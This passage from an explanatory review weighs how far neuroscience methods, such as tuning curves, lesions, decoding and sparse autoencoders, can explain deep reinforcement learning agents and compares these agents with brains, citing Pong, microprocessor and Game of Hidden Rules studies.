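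Cross and colleagues found that brain activity during Pong resembled the DQN's later layers, but also the hand-labelled positions and velocities of the ball and paddles. A program written to track those objects would show the same resemblance without learning anything from reward. The match is good evidence that the players' brains and the DQN both track what matters in the game, but much weaker evidence that they extract this information from the image by the same steps.

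Networks trained on different objectives can also predict brain activity. *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models of brain* reports training recurrent networks to imitate the button presses of individual people playing a video game. The networks predicted those people's brain activity better than the button presses themselves did, particularly in motor, somatosensory and visual areas. These networks learned from examples of the right action, whereas a DQN learns from reward. Predicting brain activity during a game is therefore not enough to show that the brain learned the game as a DQN does.

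The early networks of Andersen and Zipser and of Mazzoni and colleagues support the same conclusion, since units in both resembled parietal neurons even though the networks learned by different rules.

Similar behaviour can also produce similar population activity in systems with different wiring. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* describes recordings from the striatum of four mice that had learned to reach for and pull an object. After the researchers aligned the recordings, the activity followed similar paths in different mice, although no two mice have the same neurons or connections. Some similarity is expected because the mice are the same species and learn in the same way, but the result shows that population activity can match closely without a match between individual cells. An agent's activity may likewise match an animal's because both make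 the same movements.

To choose between models that fit equally well, researchers need situations in which the models predict different activity. Cross and colleagues note that a DQN plays worse when the image changes in ways that were absent from its training, such as in contrast. People can probably keep playing through a modest change of this kind. If the DQN's activations changed sharply while the players' parietal activity stayed the same, the two would differ in how they extract the ball's position, even though they matched closely on ordinary frames.

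## Where the analogy between units and neurons holds and fails

Neuroscientists developed these methods for brains, and some of the assumptions behind them may not hold for an artificial network. We can test how much the methods reveal by applying them to a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the processor in an early Atari console.

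### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of a chip with 3,510 transistors. They recorded every transistor while the chip ran each game's start-up code, with nobody playing.

Jonas and Kording measured tuning by counting each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, but none of the five examples they show relates directly to a pixel's brightness. They suspect the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. A similar confound can make a unit that tracks an agent's left turns look like a food detector.

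They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by holding each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" could be misleading, because transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and the other games' start-up code may just not need those operations.

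They also reduced the chip's activity to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to the arithmetic unit and stores the result. None of the analyses produced an explanation like this.

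Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that chips contain them. They also tested only start-up code, and their lesion test had only two outcomes. The study is strong evidence that standard analyses can give familiar-looking results without explaining a system, but weaker evidence that better-designed experiments would fail too.

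### Is an agent more like a brain than a chip is?

Merel and colleagues call the methods' supposed failure on a chip "partly a misdirection". They argue that neuroscientists designed these methods to study sensation and action, often with the brain's architecture in mind, so the poor results need not carry over to a simulated rodent that sees and moves. Jonas and Kording had anticipated this reply. They point out that brains also have modules that switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks, so they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Merel and colleagues' analyses did recover the division of labour they had trained into the rodent's network, but this was a fairly easy test.

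Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer a different objection, that agents are too complex for these methods. They argue that brains are at least as complex, so methods that can't explain an agent even when researchers have full access to its activity will be of limited use for brains. That may be right, but it gives no reason to expect the methods to work on agents. Jonas and Kording reason similarly about the chip and take their results as a warning.

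Researchers have to test one property at a time to learn whether an agent resembles a brain more than a chip does. About 55% of the chip's transistors were necessary for at least one game. Meyes and colleagues' pole-balancing agent, however, generally kept its score after losing up to half of its first hidden layer, and brains can also lose many single cells without obvious harm. But one of Norton's Pong agents depended on three units, so in this respect it was more like the chip.

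The Sokoban agents offer a better test of the methods, because researchers later worked out much of how one of them plans. Decoding and editing had correctly identified its plan for the boxes, but to explain how the plan develops, researchers had to analyze the connection weights, which neuroscientists can rarely do.

### Spikes, cell types and layout

A neuron sends out brief spikes, while a unit outputs a number at every step. A neuron that fires at random times, five times a second on average, produces no spike in about 61% of tenth-of-a-second windows, so measuring its rate takes many trials. A unit's activation can be read exactly in a single step. Tuning curves, decoders and PCA use firing rates, so they also work well on activations. Methods based on spike timing, such as testing whether two cells fire within a few milliseconds of each other, have no counterpart in a standard agent.

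Neuroscientists can also silence one type of cell, for example only the inhibitory ones. Most neurons either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them, but an ordinary unit has both positive and negative outgoing weights. Repeating this experiment in an artificial network therefore requires one designed with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, like the network in which Wang and colleagues found grid-like units.

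Sorting units into types by their connections can mislead. An analysis of the chip's wiring found several "types" of transistor, including some that stored a state and others that mostly inverted a signal, although the chip has only one physical type. The types described the transistors' roles in the circuit. Clusters of units in an agent may also describe roles, so they shouldn't count as evidence of distinct cell types.

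Brain scans and field potentials (electrical signals from many cells near an electrode) average over neighbouring cells, so they are most informative when neighbours do related things. Averaging over neighbouring units is meaningless in a fully connected layer, where the order of the units is arbitrary, but it can be useful in a convolutional layer, which has a spatial layout. Averages can mislead even when the layout is meaningful. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over patches of the chip, they found rhythms that differed between regions, much as in brains, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.

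Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed 90% of their network's connections to make its connectivity more like a brain's, where published estimates of sparsity range from 70% to 94%. They removed the weakest connections, so the network matches a brain in the proportion of connections missing but not necessarily in which ones are missing.

### Noise and gates

An agent's units have no noise, so a decoder can use differences in activation that noise could hide in a neuron. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.500 near food and 0.501 elsewhere. A decoder could separate the two cases perfectly, but if the unit fluctuated at random by about 0.1, as a neuron might, the decoder would do little better than guessing. Adding noise to the activations before fitting the decoder shows how much of its accuracy depends on such tiny differences.

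Neuroscientists also study noise correlations, the fluctuations that neurons share when the stimulus stays the same. In most agents, such fluctuations can only come from differences in what the agent did and saw.

The gates of recurrent cells complicate the choice of what to record. An electrode that records spikes picks up a neuron's output, so the closest counterpart in an LSTM is its output, not its cell state. Merel and colleagues evoked spins by overwriting cell states, which changes the network's memory and so differs from making neurons fire. The gated recurrent units in the ForageWorld agent avoid this problem because a single state serves as both memory and output.

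### Learning, bodies and development

Brains may not learn by backpropagation. This matters most when comparing how agents and animals learn, such as whether spatial cells appear in the same order during training as in young rats. A young rat also has a growing body, maturing senses, and wiring that its genes helped set up, whereas the virtual rodent had a fixed adult body. One of the virtual rodent's four tasks was also hard enough to learn that Merel and colleagues first trained a separate specialist network to guide it.

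Learning also affects what a lesion experiment measures. Brains can reorganise after damage, so an animal tested weeks later may have partly recovered. Researchers usually freeze an agent's weights when they ablate its units, so the experiment measures only the immediate effect. To imitate a long-term lesion, they would have to keep the units silent while the agent continued learning.

Comparisons with brain recordings also depend on the agent's body. Merel and colleagues point out that their virtual rodent has far fewer actuators and touch sensors than a rat, very different vision, and no smell, hearing or whiskers. If a rat's neurons respond to a wall because its whiskers touch it, any similar response in the virtual rodent must have a different cause. Even when the two make the same movement, some of their activity may differ because their senses differ.

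### The choice of axes

Methods that examine single units assume that the individual unit is a meaningful thing to measure. Suppose one unit's activation equals the pole's angle $a$, another's equals its angular velocity $b$, and the next layer computes $3a + b$. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that the two units carry

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt 2}$$

The next layer can compensate by changing its weights from 3 and 1 to about 2.83 and −1.41, because $2.83u - 1.41v$ is again $3a + b$. The agent then behaves exactly as it did. A linear decoder can recover angle and velocity as well as before, and PCA and CKA give the same results.

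The rotation changes single-unit results. If angle and velocity are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each original unit has a correlation of 1 with its own variable and 0 with the other. After the rotation, $u$ has a correlation of 0.71 with both variables, and $v$ has a correlation of −0.71 with angle and 0.71 with velocity, so both units show mixed selectivity. Ablation results also change, because setting the original angle unit to zero leaves the next layer with $b$, while setting $u$ to zero leaves it with $a - b$.

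A network can't always make this change, because most layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately. The common ReLU function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If the summed inputs to two units are 1 and −1, their activations are 1 and 0, and rotating these activations gives 0.71 and −0.71. Rotating the inputs first gives 0 and −1.41, so both activations are 0. The two orders give different results, and a ReLU unit can't output −0.71 anyway. The function therefore treats the units' own axes differently from other directions.

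Applying a non-linear function to each unit separately only partly fixes the axes. If two ReLU units stay above zero on every input the agent receives, they act linearly, and a rotated version can work just as well if added constants keep both units positive. A non-linear function can also act on a mixture of variables as easily as on one, so the special axes need not match variables that people have names for. Some layers have no non-linear function at all. Banino and colleagues' grid-like units were in a linear layer, although dropout may have made the units' axes special there by silencing individual units.

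An investigator can test whether the units are special by rotating the recorded activations at random and repeating the analysis. If random directions look tuned as often as units do, the tuning is weak evidence that units are special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes such a case. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that most strongly activated individual neurons and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for random directions. In image classifiers, however, the damage from removing single units was more concentrated on particular classes than the damage from removing random mixtures of units. Whether units are special may therefore depend on the network and the measure.

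### More features than units

A unit may also mix variables because the layer represents more of them than it has units, which researchers call superposition. They call the represented variables "features". Shi and colleagues explain it with two features in a single unit. Suppose an agent sees a cow on 5% of steps and a predator on another, independent 5%. The unit outputs 1 for a cow, −1 for a predator, and 0 for neither or both. The next layer can read "cow" from positive values and "predator" from negative ones, and is wrong only when both are present, on 0.25% of steps. If $p$ is the share of steps on which each feature is present, the share of its variance that this method explains is

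$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 95% for $p = 0.05$. The best linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A poor linear decoding score therefore doesn't show that a variable is absent.

Sharing works well only if the features rarely occur together. If a cow is in view on half of the steps when a predator is, the same reading explains only 47% of each feature's variance. An agent's policy influences how often features occur together, because it determines where the agent goes. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* gives a theory of how this can keep an agent stuck. The agent's representation suits the situations its policy leads to, which can make a better alternative look worse than it is.

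A unit that responds to several variables isn't enough to show superposition. In the rotation example, two units carried two variables, and neither variable interfered with the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that mixed units can appear even when a network has enough units for all its features. Norton's agents may be an example. With trainable visual layers, 55 to 64 of the 64 units were active, but with fixed random visual layers, some Pong agents used only 1 to 3. If those few units mix variables, a shortage of units can't be the reason, because about 60 were idle. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), by contrast, assumes that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units.

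Superposition also affects comparisons between networks. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis showing that the results of RSA, CKA and linear regression depend on how a network arranges its features. Two networks with the same features can look less alike than two that share only some of them.

### Replacing units with learned features

If units are the wrong thing to measure, researchers can try to learn better features to measure instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Each entry in $z$ is a learned feature. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied one to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to put nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according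 to a rule that the agent never sees. This version had two possible rules, and no shape belonged in the same bucket under both.

The agent was a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. It often tried a move that fitted one rule and switched to the other rule if the game rejected the move. Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the agent's saved activations by minimising

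$$\lVert \hat h - h\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert \hat\ell - \ell\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises active features. The third is the error in predicting the agent's action scores $\ell$ from the features.

For each shape and bucket, they selected the features that, when active, coincided with the agent choosing that shape or bucket on at least 80% of steps. At least one selected feature was active on 78.5% of decisions involving a given shape and on 100% of those involving a given bucket. The bucket result is weaker than the 100% suggests, because each feature adds its own false alarms. When any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

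One feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent trying out one rule. This interpretation fits the agent's strategy, but the feature could encode only the chosen shape and bucket at the start of an episode.

The features were also trained to predict the agent's action scores, so it is unsurprising that they reveal which bucket it chose. Tan and colleagues don't compare the features with the layer's original 256 activations, so we don't know how much they improve on single units. Another reason for caution is Shi and colleagues' finding that autoencoders whose features had barely moved from random starting directions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

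Tan and colleagues also don't report changing any features to see whether the agent's moves change. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) includes this step for robot policies that follow written instructions. The researchers use key moments in a movement to choose candidate features, then alter those features while the policy is acting.

### The case for abstract models

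Duarte, Al-Hejji and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* that agents can teach neuroscientists about brains despite these differences. Reviewers had objected to their work because brains probably don't use backpropagation and because their agents leave out genetics, specific brain structures and cell signaling.

Some researchers argue that every model leaves things out, and that a model with all the detail of a brain would be as hard to understand as the brain. They compare such a model to the map in a Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts and therefore useless. Agents are more detailed than a block diagram and less detailed than an animal, so these researchers consider them suitable for finding general principles of learning. Agents are also much easier to alter than animals. Duarte and colleagues impaired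 agents' networks in ways that resemble changes seen in depression and schizophrenia, and observed behaviour similar to that of patients and animals with these conditions.

The strongest objection is that an abstract model replaces biological details with engineering ones, which may affect the result just as much. Duarte and colleagues give the example of Banino and colleagues' network, which they say developed grid-like units when trained to track its position. Their summary leaves out the place-cell targets and the regularisation, engineering choices that may matter as much as tracking position.

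This objection is much weaker when a model makes a prediction that recordings could contradict. Duarte and colleagues also cite Dabney and colleagues' test of whether dopamine cells in mice represent a distribution of possible rewards. Its evidence came from the mice, so it doesn't depend on whether the artificial network learned as a brain does. The models of depression and schizophrenia need a similar test, because many kinds of damage might make an agent behave like a patient. The resemblance would be much better evidence about a disorder if the damage that resembles it reproduced its symptoms and equally severe damage of other kinds did not.
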